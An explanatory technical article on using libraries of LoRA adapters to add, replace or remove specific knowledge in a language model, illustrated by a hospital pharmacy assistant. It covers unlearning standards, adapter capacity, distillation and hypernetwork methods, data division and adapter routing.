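# Updating or removing one topic's knowledge in a language model with a library of adapters

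## What is an adapter library, and what would it mean to update or remove a topic?

An adapter library adds knowledge to a language model in separate pieces. The developer keeps a trained model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each body of documents. Each adapter is a separate file, so the developer can retrain, replace or delete one without changing the others. Ordinary training doesn't allow this because it stores everything the model learns in one shared set of weights.

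Suppose a hospital group runs an assistant for its pharmacists, using a language model trained on its own drug guidance and on articles licensed from several medical publishers. One publisher ends its licence, and the hospital group must remove that publisher's articles from the model. A few months later, new guidance lowers the maximum dose of some drugs, and the hospital group must replace last year's figures. Both times, it wants to change one part of the model's knowledge and leave the rest as it was. Removing the publisher's articles should not, for example, make the assistant worse at paediatrics.

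Publishers do make such demands. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports one against Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is a common source of training data. Deleting pages from an archive is routine, but removing their content from models already trained on them is harder. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a library designed with data withdrawals in mind, gives the example of The Stack, a collection of source code. Programmers can opt out of its future versions, but that doesn't change models trained on the earlier ones.

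### Why one set of weights is hard to edit

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the prediction error, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce that error, and takes a small step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

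Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the step size. An article on blood thinners and a recipe for soup both change the same $\theta$. Deletion is hard because the gradient at each step depends on the weights produced by the previous steps. Suppose the publisher's article came up at step 1,000. The developer could have recorded that step's update and could now subtract it, but every later update was computed from weights that the article had changed, so those updates would still reflect its effect.

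Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe two more obstacles in *Machine Unlearning*. First, training is partly random because the program shuffles its batches and runs many computations in parallel, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Second, there is no efficient way to measure how much one document contributed to the final weights of a deep network. The developer can therefore only go back to a copy of the model saved before training reached the document, if one exists, or train again from scratch.

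Updating or removing a topic would be easier if each topic had its own place in the network. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, using four weight matrices called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported that the feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and described these parts as a kind of memory. Each row of the first feed-forward matrix responds to certain patterns in the text, and a matching row of the second pushes the prediction toward certain next words.

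These memory cells resemble a filing cabinet to some extent. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every cell. But the annotators found 3.6 patterns per cell on average, and a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 cells in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every cell in it, so the prediction came from the cells in combination. Nothing in these findings points to a separate group of cells that holds one publisher's articles.

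### How a LoRA adapter works

A library makes the drawers by adding weights. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fit one large model to many tasks. Let $W$ be one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training leaves $W$ frozen and learns a change to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

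The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, so the product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For an input $x$, $A$ maps its $k$ numbers to $r$ numbers, $B$ maps those to $d$ numbers, and the model adds the scaled result to the ordinary output $Wx$. Before training, $A$ holds random numbers and $B$ holds zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until it is trained.

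A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. These dimensions are realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 4,096 as the width of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model and 14,336 as the inner width of its feed-forward parts. A 4,096 by 14,336 feed-forward matrix has 58.7 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 294,912, about 0.5% as many. The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, and at rank 2,048 the adapter for the square matrix would have as many weights as the matrix itself.

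An adapter has one such pair for every matrix the developer adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapting all the matrices worked better, and that the feed-forward matrices mattered most. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on all the matrices has about 3 million parameters at rank 1 and somewhat under 50 million at rank 16. The rank-16 adapter takes up less than 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

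Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task requires only a low-rank change to its weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, such as turning questions into database queries. The base model already had most of the ability those tasks needed. Storing a table of maximum doses is different because it requires precise facts. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that success at adapting a model to a task does not make an adapter a reliable store of such facts.

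### The parts of a library and what one can do with them

An adapter library has a frozen base model, a set of adapters and a router. The base model supplies grammar, reasoning and general knowledge. Each adapter is trained on one group of data, which may be a source, a topic or a cluster of similar documents. The router selects an adapter for each query, or for each token. The hospital's library might have one adapter for each publisher and one for the drug guidance, and a question about warfarin doses should go to the drug guidance adapter.

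Some libraries also merge adapters, that is, they combine several into one weight change. For adapters of the same rank and scaling, a weighted sum would be

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} \sum_i w_i B_i A_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the router gives to adapter $i$. Merging is optional, and a library can equally well load one adapter at a time.

Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, built a library from 256 language tasks, with one adapter either for each task or for each cluster of similar tasks. They added the router after training the adapters. This order matters for maintenance because people can train adapters at different times and places and add them to the library as they arrive. They wanted to improve performance on new tasks and did not address removal, but a hospital with a departing publisher would want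 a library built the same way.

Adapters take little storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes as one base model with 100 adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as 100 full copies. An operator can add $BA$ into $W$ and store the sum, which doesn't slow down queries but limits that copy of the model to one adapter until the operator subtracts $BA$ again. Alternatively, the operator can keep the adapter separate and compute its contribution as each query comes in. Current serving software can hold many adapters in memory and apply different ones to different queries in the same batch, as Thinking Machines notes, so a library can serve many topics at once without a merged copy for each.

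Three operations change what such a library contains.

To *retrain* an adapter, the developer discards its weights and trains a new one on the same group of data, after removing any withdrawn documents and amending any that need correction. The developer has to start over because the withdrawn documents helped set the old weights. Retraining is possible only if the developer has kept the remaining documents.

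*Replacing* an adapter means training a new one on new material and using it instead of the old one. This suits the drug guidance, where a complete new edition replaces the previous one.

*Deleting* an adapter means erasing its file and removing it from the router's list. If the departing publisher's articles have their own adapter, the hospital can delete it without any training. If they share an adapter with other publishers' articles, deleting it would also remove the knowledge from those articles, so the hospital has to retrain the adapter on the articles that remain.

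### The standard for success

After the hospital carries out one of these operations, it needs a way to tell whether the result is right. Research on machine unlearning, the removal of training data's influence from a trained model, provides a definition. It divides the training data $D$ into the *forget set* $F$, the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* $R$, which is everything else. The result is compared with a model trained on $R$ alone.

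*Exact unlearning* is removal that leaves the model as if it had been trained without $F$ from the start. Because training is random, the definition compares probabilities rather than weights. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) require the unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as training on $R$. The usual method is to retrain whatever parts were exposed to $F$. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) prefer the name "structural removal", since "exact" can lead readers to believe that the method can cleanly remove anything they might name.

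*Post-hoc unlearning* trains the finished model further to suppress the chosen knowledge, with no guarantee that the knowledge is gone. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes the typical method as minimising the sum of two terms, one that penalises good performance on the forget set and one that protects performance on the retain set. This is meant to produce a model close to the retrained one without the computation that retraining requires.

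For an update, the reference is a model trained on $R$ together with the new drug guidance, $N$. The changed model should match this reference on the doses that changed and on everything else, including paediatrics and spelling.

This standard is stricter than it looks, because a model cannot meet it just by refusing to answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that many tests score a model as having forgotten when it fails to reproduce the reference answer. A model that refuses every question on the subject gets a perfect score on these tests, although the retrained model would often have given a partly correct answer. A model can also meet the standard while still knowing much of what the deleted documents said, because the retrained model may know it too. If five publishers reported the same drug trial, a model trained without one publisher's account can learn the result from the other four.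 *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing the account should take away only the additional knowledge that came from it.

Removing a departing publisher's documents and removing a forbidden topic are therefore different jobs. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular documents. They would keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, judged against a model trained without any example of that concept. Yoon and colleagues would do nearly the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for the removal of precisely specified documents and using other terms for the rest. The choice of forget set matters more than the name. The two jobs coincide when the forget set contains every document on the topic, and sorting a library by topic is an attempt to meet that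 condition for the library's training data.

This standard is impractical for large models because retraining one from scratch to check a single deletion takes too much computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the training data among several separate models, so that deleting a document requires retraining only the model trained on it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) cautions that guarantees of this kind do not carry over to language models whose parameters all train on all the data. An adapter library restores the division at a smaller scale, so the hospital needs to retrain only one adapter, which it has the computing resources to do.

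### When a model no longer uses something it still holds

With even less work, the hospital could keep the publisher's adapter on disk and set the router never to select it. Users would notice no difference from deletion, since the model would no longer use the articles. But the weights that hold them would still exist, and anyone with access to the file could load it again. The weights could also survive in a forgotten backup or a copy of the model with the adapter merged in. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns what shaped the weights, from suppression, which concerns what the model outputs. Neither implies the other. For example, a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce a recognisable Spiderman, because it generalises from other material.

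Which of the two a publisher can demand depends partly on the law, which is unsettled. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I decided a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court treated both memorising lyrics inside the model and delivering them to users as reproduction. According to the law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, it made no difference to the court that the lyrics existed only as probability values distributed over many parameters. On that view, an output filter would leave part of the infringement in place. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* noted that the ruling was not yet final and that a British court had recently held that AI models are not infringing copies.

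A library has an advantage when the weights themselves matter, because erasing every copy of an adapter returns $W'$ to $W$ exactly. However, anything the base model had already learned about the topic stays in its frozen weights.

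## How much knowledge can one adapter hold, and how is it put there?

Deleting or replacing an adapter is only useful if the adapter held the documents' content. Back and colleagues tested this by training adapters on made-up facts and counting how many the model could then recall.

### How capacity depends on rank

The experiments used two datasets. One is a phone book of fictional names and numbers, where an answer counts as correct only if every character is right. The other, CounterFact, contains false statements about real things, such as "Paris is in Italy", so the adapter has to override what the base model already learned. The adapters had ranks from 2 to 1,024 and were trained on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of this data, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as base models.

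Higher-rank adapters stored more. With 8,000 to 14,000 tokens of CounterFact, the score rose steadily from rank 2 to rank 1,024. At every rank, recall held up to a certain load and then dropped sharply, and lower ranks reached that point sooner.

Extra rank also brought diminishing returns. Back and colleagues measured how much an adapter stores for its size:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{T_{\max}}{N_{\text{params}}}$$

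Here $T_{\max}$ is the largest load, in tokens, at which performance stays above a chosen threshold, and $N_{\text{params}}$ is the number of weights in the adapter. Efficiency peaked at small ranks such as 4 and then declined, which is a reason to use many small adapters rather than one large one.

The limits they found come from one training schedule and probably don't show how much an adapter could hold. Every run on these facts lasted 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, so training on more facts meant repeating each one fewer times. In a further test, a single rank-32 adapter struggled with a phone book of 64,000 tokens, or some 2,400 entries at about 27 tokens each. If each example was one entry, training covered the book only about five times. Ten random digits contain 33 bits of information, so all the phone numbers together come to about 10 kilobytes, while the adapter takes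 up more than 150 megabytes. Training is therefore a more likely bottleneck than the adapter's size.

Adapting only the feed-forward matrices worked better than adapting only the attention matrices in every test, which fits the description of the feed-forward parts as a memory. Adapting the first half of the layers was generally better than adapting the second half. But some of these partial adapters didn't train reliably, so Back and colleagues adapted all the matrices in their main experiments.

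### Why raw text makes poor training material

Training an adapter on a single article with next-token prediction, the method that produced the base model, is a poor way to teach it what the article says. Pretraining data repeats an important fact many times in different wordings, but a new article may state it only once. The adapter can then reduce its prediction error by memorising the order of the words. It may correctly finish the sentence "The maximum daily dose is" and still fail when a pharmacist asks whether 60 milligrams is too much. *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "perplexity curse", in which the error on the text falls quickly but the model cannot retrieve all the knowledge in it.

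A developer can get around this by having a language model rewrite the document first. Back and colleagues took the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and had GPT-4.1 turn each one into question-answer pairs, summaries or full rewrites. They trained adapters on these texts, asked 30 questions about each paper, and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 10.

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
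|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 3.187 | 4.587 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.893 | 5.409 | 1,401 |
| Pairs and raw text | 6.300 | 5.371 | 1,841 |
| Pairs and 8 summaries | 6.380 | 5.662 | 2,995 |
| Pairs and 4 rewrites | 6.650 | 5.427 | 3,004 |
| All of these | 6.822 | 5.614 | 4,088 |

Question-answer pairs raised Llama's score by 85% with only about 50% more tokens, but the gain on Qwen was much smaller. When Back and colleagues tried each format alone, question-answer pairs scored highest, followed by summaries, rewrites and raw text. They acknowledge that the pairs may have done best partly because the test also consists of questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because summaries and rewrites also beat raw text without that advantage.

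The grading scale describes answers from 4 to 6 as partly correct, with a significant error or omission, and answers from 7 to 9 as mostly correct. The best average, 6.8, would not be good enough for a table of maximum doses. The quality of the generated text also matters, since adapters trained on pairs from GPT-4.1 did better than adapters trained on pairs from Llama-3.1-8B. If the generating model gets a dose wrong, the wrong dose goes into the adapter, so the hospital would have to check the generated text against its guidance.

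### Deep context distillation

Language models are usually good at answering questions about a document in their context. Caccia and colleagues use this ability to train the adapter, in a method called deep context distillation. The teacher is the base model with the document in its context. The student is the same base model with an adapter attached, and it is trained to behave like the teacher without the document.

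The process has four steps:

1. The developer splits the document into passages of about 2,000 tokens and has a model write summaries or question-answer pairs about each passage.
2. The base model processes this generated text with the passage in front of it. The training program records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, as well as its hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
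3. The base model with the adapter processes the same generated text without the passage.
4. The training program adjusts the adapter to bring the second set of results closer to the first.

For a passage $C$, a generated text $S$ and adapter weights $\theta$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid C)\,\|\,p(S;\theta)\big) + \sum_l \frac{1}{Z^l}\,\big\|h^l_{S \mid C} - h^l_{S;\theta}\big\|_1$$

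The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are equal. The second term adds up the differences between the two models' hidden states $h^l$ at each layer $l$. Dividing each layer's difference by $Z^l$, the total size of the teacher's hidden state, stops layers with large values from dominating the sum.

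Suppose the passage gives a maximum dose of 40 milligrams. After the words "The highest daily dose is", the teacher puts nearly all its probability on 40, while the base model without the passage spreads it over many numbers. Training closes this gap, and it gives more information per token than ordinary training because the target is a probability for every possible next token, not just the one in the text.

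Caccia and colleagues trained one rank-16 adapter per document and tested it on questions about that document. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8% without an adapter. It scored 27.0% with adapters trained by next-token prediction on the raw documents, which was no improvement. It scored 31.1% with adapters trained by distillation on the documents' own text, and 39.0% when the distillation used generated summaries and question-answer pairs.

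Adding a second adapter, trained on other documents to answer questions of this type, raised the score to 59.1%. The second adapter alone scored 39.3%, so the document adapters contributed about 20 points. This suggests that an adapter may hold more knowledge than the model can readily use.

Most of the improvement over raw documents in Caccia and colleagues' tests came from the generated text. Raw documents scored 27.0%, while ordinary next-token training on a wider mix of generated text from stronger models scored 36.6%. Distillation on the same text scored 40.0%. When Back and colleagues retested the distillation method on Llama-3.1-8B, it did slightly better than their own undistilled adapter on NarrativeQA, a test with much longer documents, but scored only 30.2% on QuALITY, against 42.4% for the undistilled adapter. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. A developer with limited time should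 therefore work on the generated text first.

### What new facts do to old ones

The hospital also needs the assistant to keep answering other questions correctly while the adapter is active. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured both the facts a model gained and the facts it lost in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 factual questions, several times each. The model got 2,732 of them right every time, 3,931 right some of the time, and the remaining 14,373 wrong every time. They then trained rank-1 adapters, on the feed-forward matrices only, to answer between 1 and 3,000 of the questions the model had never got right.

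The table shows the results of training on the new facts alone. The "improved" and "worsened" columns give the rates at which facts moved between the categories "always", "sometimes" and "never". MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

| New facts | New facts recalled | Improved | Worsened | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
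| None | – | – | – | 0.677 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.682 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.021 | 0.245 | 0.615 | 0.305 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 0.660 | 0.306 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.067 | 0.172 | 0.663 | 0.304 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.096 | 0.195 | 0.649 | 0.290 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.579 | 0.294 |

Recall was close to perfect throughout. These adapters have only about 1.8 million weights each, yet one recalled 98% of 3,000 facts. The test was easier than the phone-book test because most answers were names, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the response. Still, the result supports the suspicion that training limited the phone-book results more than adapter capacity did.

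Training on ten new facts damaged the model's other knowledge more than training on a hundred. After training on ten, the model never gave the right answer to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. Pletenev and colleagues traced part of this damage to a few answers that the model began giving to many questions. Before the training, its most common correct answer was "Animalia", which was correct 661 times. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times.

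After training on ten or more facts, the model also almost never declined to answer. Before training, it had declined about 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". For a pharmacist, an invented dose is much worse than no answer. The training data may explain some of this change, because it contained only short, definite answers and no refusals.

Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in one already-known fact for each of 3,000 new ones reduced the losses and raised MMLU from 0.579 to 0.623, but lowered recall to 92%. Adding ten paraphrases of each new question kept recall at 99%, but MMLU fell to 0.441. The generated text recommended above may also harm unrelated abilities. Back and colleagues found that more of it improves recall, but they did not test its effect on those abilities.

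A library can avoid much of this damage by loading an adapter only for questions in its own domain. A drug guidance adapter that makes the model worse at geography does no harm if the router never selects it for geography questions. But the loss of refusals would affect drug questions, where the router does select the adapter, so the hospital should include questions the guidance doesn't answer when it trains and tests the adapter.

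### Networks that write an adapter in one pass

All these methods train each adapter separately. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can replace that training with a single calculation. The developer trains the hypernetwork once on many documents, and it can then produce the matrices $A$ and $B$ from a new document.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train such a network to imitate context distillation. The frozen base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork converts each layer's internal activations into a rank-8 adapter for one of that layer's feed-forward matrices. For a long document, it makes a separate adapter for each chunk and joins them into one of higher rank, so capacity grows with length. During training, the program compares the answers of the base model that has the document in front of it with the answers of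 the base model that has only the generated adapter, and adjusts the hypernetwork to bring them together:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_{\phi}(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the frozen base model. The hypernetwork, with weights $\phi$, produces the adapter $H_\phi(c)$ for the document. The main difference from the method of Caccia and colleagues is that training adjusts $\phi$ over millions of documents, instead of adjusting a separate adapter for each document.

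*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as part of the hypernetwork. It appends 148 trainable "memory" tokens to the document, and the base model, with a permanent adapter, condenses the document into those tokens' hidden states. A small transformer then turns the hidden states into an adapter for every layer. SHINE also passes information from later layers back to earlier ones, whereas in Doc-to-LoRA a layer's adapter depends only on activations from earlier layers.

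Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE both produce adapters much faster than distillation or fine-tuning. On one set of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA made an adapter in 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, while ordinary distillation with generated questions took from 73 seconds to nearly 8 minutes. SHINE took 0.3 seconds per document, compared with 29.3 seconds for fine-tuning.

Accuracy depends heavily on the document. On short encyclopedia passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with a Doc-to-LoRA adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. On three tests with longer documents, it reached about 85%, 48% and 54%. SHINE scored 55.6 on questions about short web passages, compared with 69.4 when the model could read the text and 23.2 with neither text nor adapter. A version for long documents scored 22.0 on one test where reading the text gave 49.7. Both groups report better results than separate training,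 but they gave that training a small budget. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions per document would outperform their method.

They also found a side effect like the one Pletenev and colleagues reported. When they generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked unrelated questions, the score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. They attribute the drop to the hypernetwork's training, in which every question concerned the document, so the generated adapters treat any question as if it does too.

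These networks shift computation from making each adapter to training the hypernetwork. As *vSFT* (2026) points out, the developer can store and edit the knowledge as text and turn it into an adapter only when needed. The hospital could correct one dose in a document and have a new adapter within a second. But the hypernetwork needs a lot of training data. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts, and Liu and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, followed by question-answering data. A hypernetwork normally works with only one base model, so changing the base model means training the hypernetwork again. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this retraining by keeping at least 90% of the hypernetwork's weights the same for every base model. It generated adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than in earlier work. With documents of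 up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, against 63.4% without the adapter. But that test gives the model all the preceding text at each step, so it measures how well the model can follow the document, which is easier than answering questions about it.

Speed is a weak reason to choose this method for the drug guidance, because the hospital replaces that guidance only a few times a year and can wait an hour for a more accurate adapter. A generated adapter might also fail to override last year's doses if the base model had learned them. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that such adapters can fail to replace a fact that the base model holds strongly. One-pass adapters make more sense for material that changes daily, or for a library with so many documents that training each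 adapter separately would take too long.

### Can one adapter absorb a whole archive?

A publisher's archive is much larger than anything in these experiments. Ten thousand articles of 5,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens, 2,500 times the largest load in Back and colleagues' main capacity tests. The evidence at this scale comes from a separate debate about whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights.

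Early results were discouraging. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using up to billions of tokens. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less, but it also did less damage to the model's other abilities, which is an advantage for a library.

Later experiments by Thinking Machines explain much of the gap. LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at roughly one bit per token. At those rates, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold between 80 and 100 million bits, enough for the publisher's 50 million tokens. A corpus of 20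 billion tokens would need at least 200 times that capacity, which is more than any adapter of ordinary size has.

But this arithmetic gives only an upper limit, and the phone-book adapter failed far below it. Thinking Machines also judged its supervised training by prediction error, which can fall without the model learning to answer questions about the text. If the drug guidance runs to tens of thousands of tokens, it is close to the sizes at which researchers have tested recall. For the publisher's archive, the hospital would have to test recall itself before relying on a single adapter, or divide the articles among several.

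## How is the data divided, and how does the model pick the right adapter?

If the hospital divides its articles among several adapters, it has to decide which articles to group together and how the router will choose an adapter. These decisions affect each other, because a grouping that makes deletion easy can make the right adapter hard to find.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The simplest way to divide the data is by owner, with one adapter for each publisher. The hospital already knows who supplied each article, so it doesn't have to analyse the text. Dividing by date is just as simple and suits material that arrives in batches, such as yearly editions of the drug guidance. Fleshman and colleagues designed AdapterSwap for such batches and for collections in which only some users may see certain documents. Those collections have to be divided by permission, since a user who may not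 read a document shouldn't get answers from an adapter trained on it.

To divide the articles by topic, someone has to label them. If nobody has time for that, software can group them by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each article to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its articles' embeddings and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. One cluster may be mostly about anticoagulants and another mostly about vaccines. An article on vaccinating patients who take anticoagulants will go into only one cluster, even though it covers both topics.

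A developer can also group tasks by clustering their adapters, a method Ostapenko and colleagues introduced in 2024 as model-based clustering. They had noticed that training one adapter on two tasks worked better when the tasks' separate adapters had similar weights. They therefore used 40% of their training budget to train a separate adapter for each of 256 tasks, then compared the weights of every pair and sorted the tasks into ten clusters with k-means. With the remaining 60%, they trained one adapter per cluster to form a library of ten.

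Model-based clustering was tested on ten new tasks with Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, by averaging all ten adapters instead of routing. Accuracy was 66.7% with model-based clusters, 66.1% with clusters based on the tasks' embeddings, and 66.4% with tasks grouped at random. Mixing examples from all the tasks at random gave 64.8%. The differences between the first three are small, and the test measured help with new tasks, not recall of facts. A hospital that wants to delete withdrawn articles has little reason to use this method, because those articles would have influenced how all the others were grouped, as well as the weights of one adapter.

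### What each division makes easy to delete

The table shows which requests the hospital could meet under each division just by deleting adapters, and which would cut across the boundaries.

| Division | Removable without retraining | A request that cuts across it |
|---|---|---|
| Source or owner | One publisher's archive | Everything about one drug |
| Date | One year or one edition | One publisher's archive |
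| Topic label | Everything filed under one topic | One publisher's archive |
| Clustered embeddings or adapters | One whole cluster | One publisher, or a topic split between clusters |

Suppose the hospital has sorted its articles into 20 clusters, and a small publisher with only 40 articles ends its licence. If those articles had fallen into clusters at random, each cluster would have a $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, chance of containing none of them. On average, 17 of the 20 adapters would have been trained on at least one, and the hospital would have to retrain all 17, whereas with one adapter per publisher it would only have to delete one file. A specialist publisher's articles would be less scattered, but those from a general medical journal could easily fall into most clusters.

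Dividing the data by topic works better when a manufacturer withdraws a drug and the hospital wants to remove everything about it. The hospital might have to change only one or two topic adapters, whereas it would probably have to retrain every adapter if they were divided by publisher.

The hospital could combine the two divisions by training a separate adapter for each publisher's articles on each topic. Ten publishers and 20 topics would make up to 200 adapters. Removing a publisher would mean deleting at most 20 adapters, and removing a topic at most ten, with no retraining. But the router would have to distinguish between up to ten adapters on anticoagulants.

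Some libraries instead share adapters between documents. In *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025), many documents share a small set of adapters, eight in one setting, and the model learns during training which mixture suits each document. This saves storage, but each document can affect several adapters, so removing one document could mean retraining all of them.

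### Matching the question to the documents

If the developer still has the documents, the router can compare the question with them. It computes an embedding $q$ of the question and compares it with the stored embedding $d_i$ of each adapter's documents, usually by cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot d_i}{\|q\| \, \|d_i\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The router loads the adapter with the highest score.

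When the library changes, the developer adds or removes an embedding and doesn't have to train the router. The weakness is that a question may not resemble the text that answers it. "Can my patient have ibuprofen?" resembles many articles about ibuprofen, but the answer may depend on a passage about warfarin.

If the data is divided by date, the router needs an extra rule for picking an adapter, because a question about a maximum dose rarely mentions a year. The router could favor the adapter for the newest edition, or the hospital could delete the adapter for the old one.

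### Arrow, SpectR and LAG

A library may also contain adapters from people who haven't shared their documents. Ostapenko and colleagues' Arrow router uses only the adapters' weights. It exploits the fact that an adapter's matrix $BA$ amplifies some inputs more than others. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Before any questions arrive, the program computes the singular value decomposition $BA = USV^\top$ for each adapter. The columns of $V$, called right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the singular values in $S$ give how much $BA$ stretches each one. The program stores the leading vector $v$, the direction that $BA$ stretches most.
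2. When a token's activation $h$ reaches the layer, the program gives each adapter the score $|v_i \cdot h|$. It ignores the sign because $-v$ is as valid a singular vector as $v$.
3. It keeps the few adapters with the highest scores.
4. It turns their scores into weights that add up to one, $w_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and combines the adapters in those proportions.

The selection is repeated for every token at every layer, so a single answer can draw on many adapters.

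Take a layer whose activations have four numbers, and two rank-2 adapters:

$$B_1A_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2,1,0,0), \qquad B_2A_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0,0,2,1), \qquad h = (3,0,2,3)$$

Adapter 1 doubles the first number, keeps the second and sets the others to zero. Adapter 2 does the same with the third and fourth. The leading vectors are therefore $v_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,0,1,0)$, and the scores are 3 and 2. If the router keeps both adapters, adapter 1 gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 0.73$ and adapter 2 gets 0.27.

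Arrow's score leaves out the 3 in the fourth position, although adapter 2 also acts on it. *SpectR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) corrects this by using all the right singular vectors. Its score is $\|V_i^\top h\|$, the length of the part of $h$ that lies in the directions the adapter acts on. In the example, adapter 1 scores 3 and adapter 2 scores $\sqrt{2^2+3^2} \approx 3.6$, so SpectR ranks adapter 2 higher.

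SpectR takes more computation than Arrow because it applies a full matrix from every adapter to every token. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) combines the two methods by using Arrow to make a shortlist and then rescoring only the adapters on it. With 1,000 rank-8 adapters and a shortlist of 20, this takes about 1,160 vector products per token for each adapted matrix, compared with 8,000 for SpectR. LAG also puts the singular values back into the second score, which becomes $\|S_iV_i^\top h\|$. This equals $\|B_iA_ih\|$, the size of the adapter's whole output.

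| Score | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 3 | 2 |
| SpectR | 3 | 3.6 |
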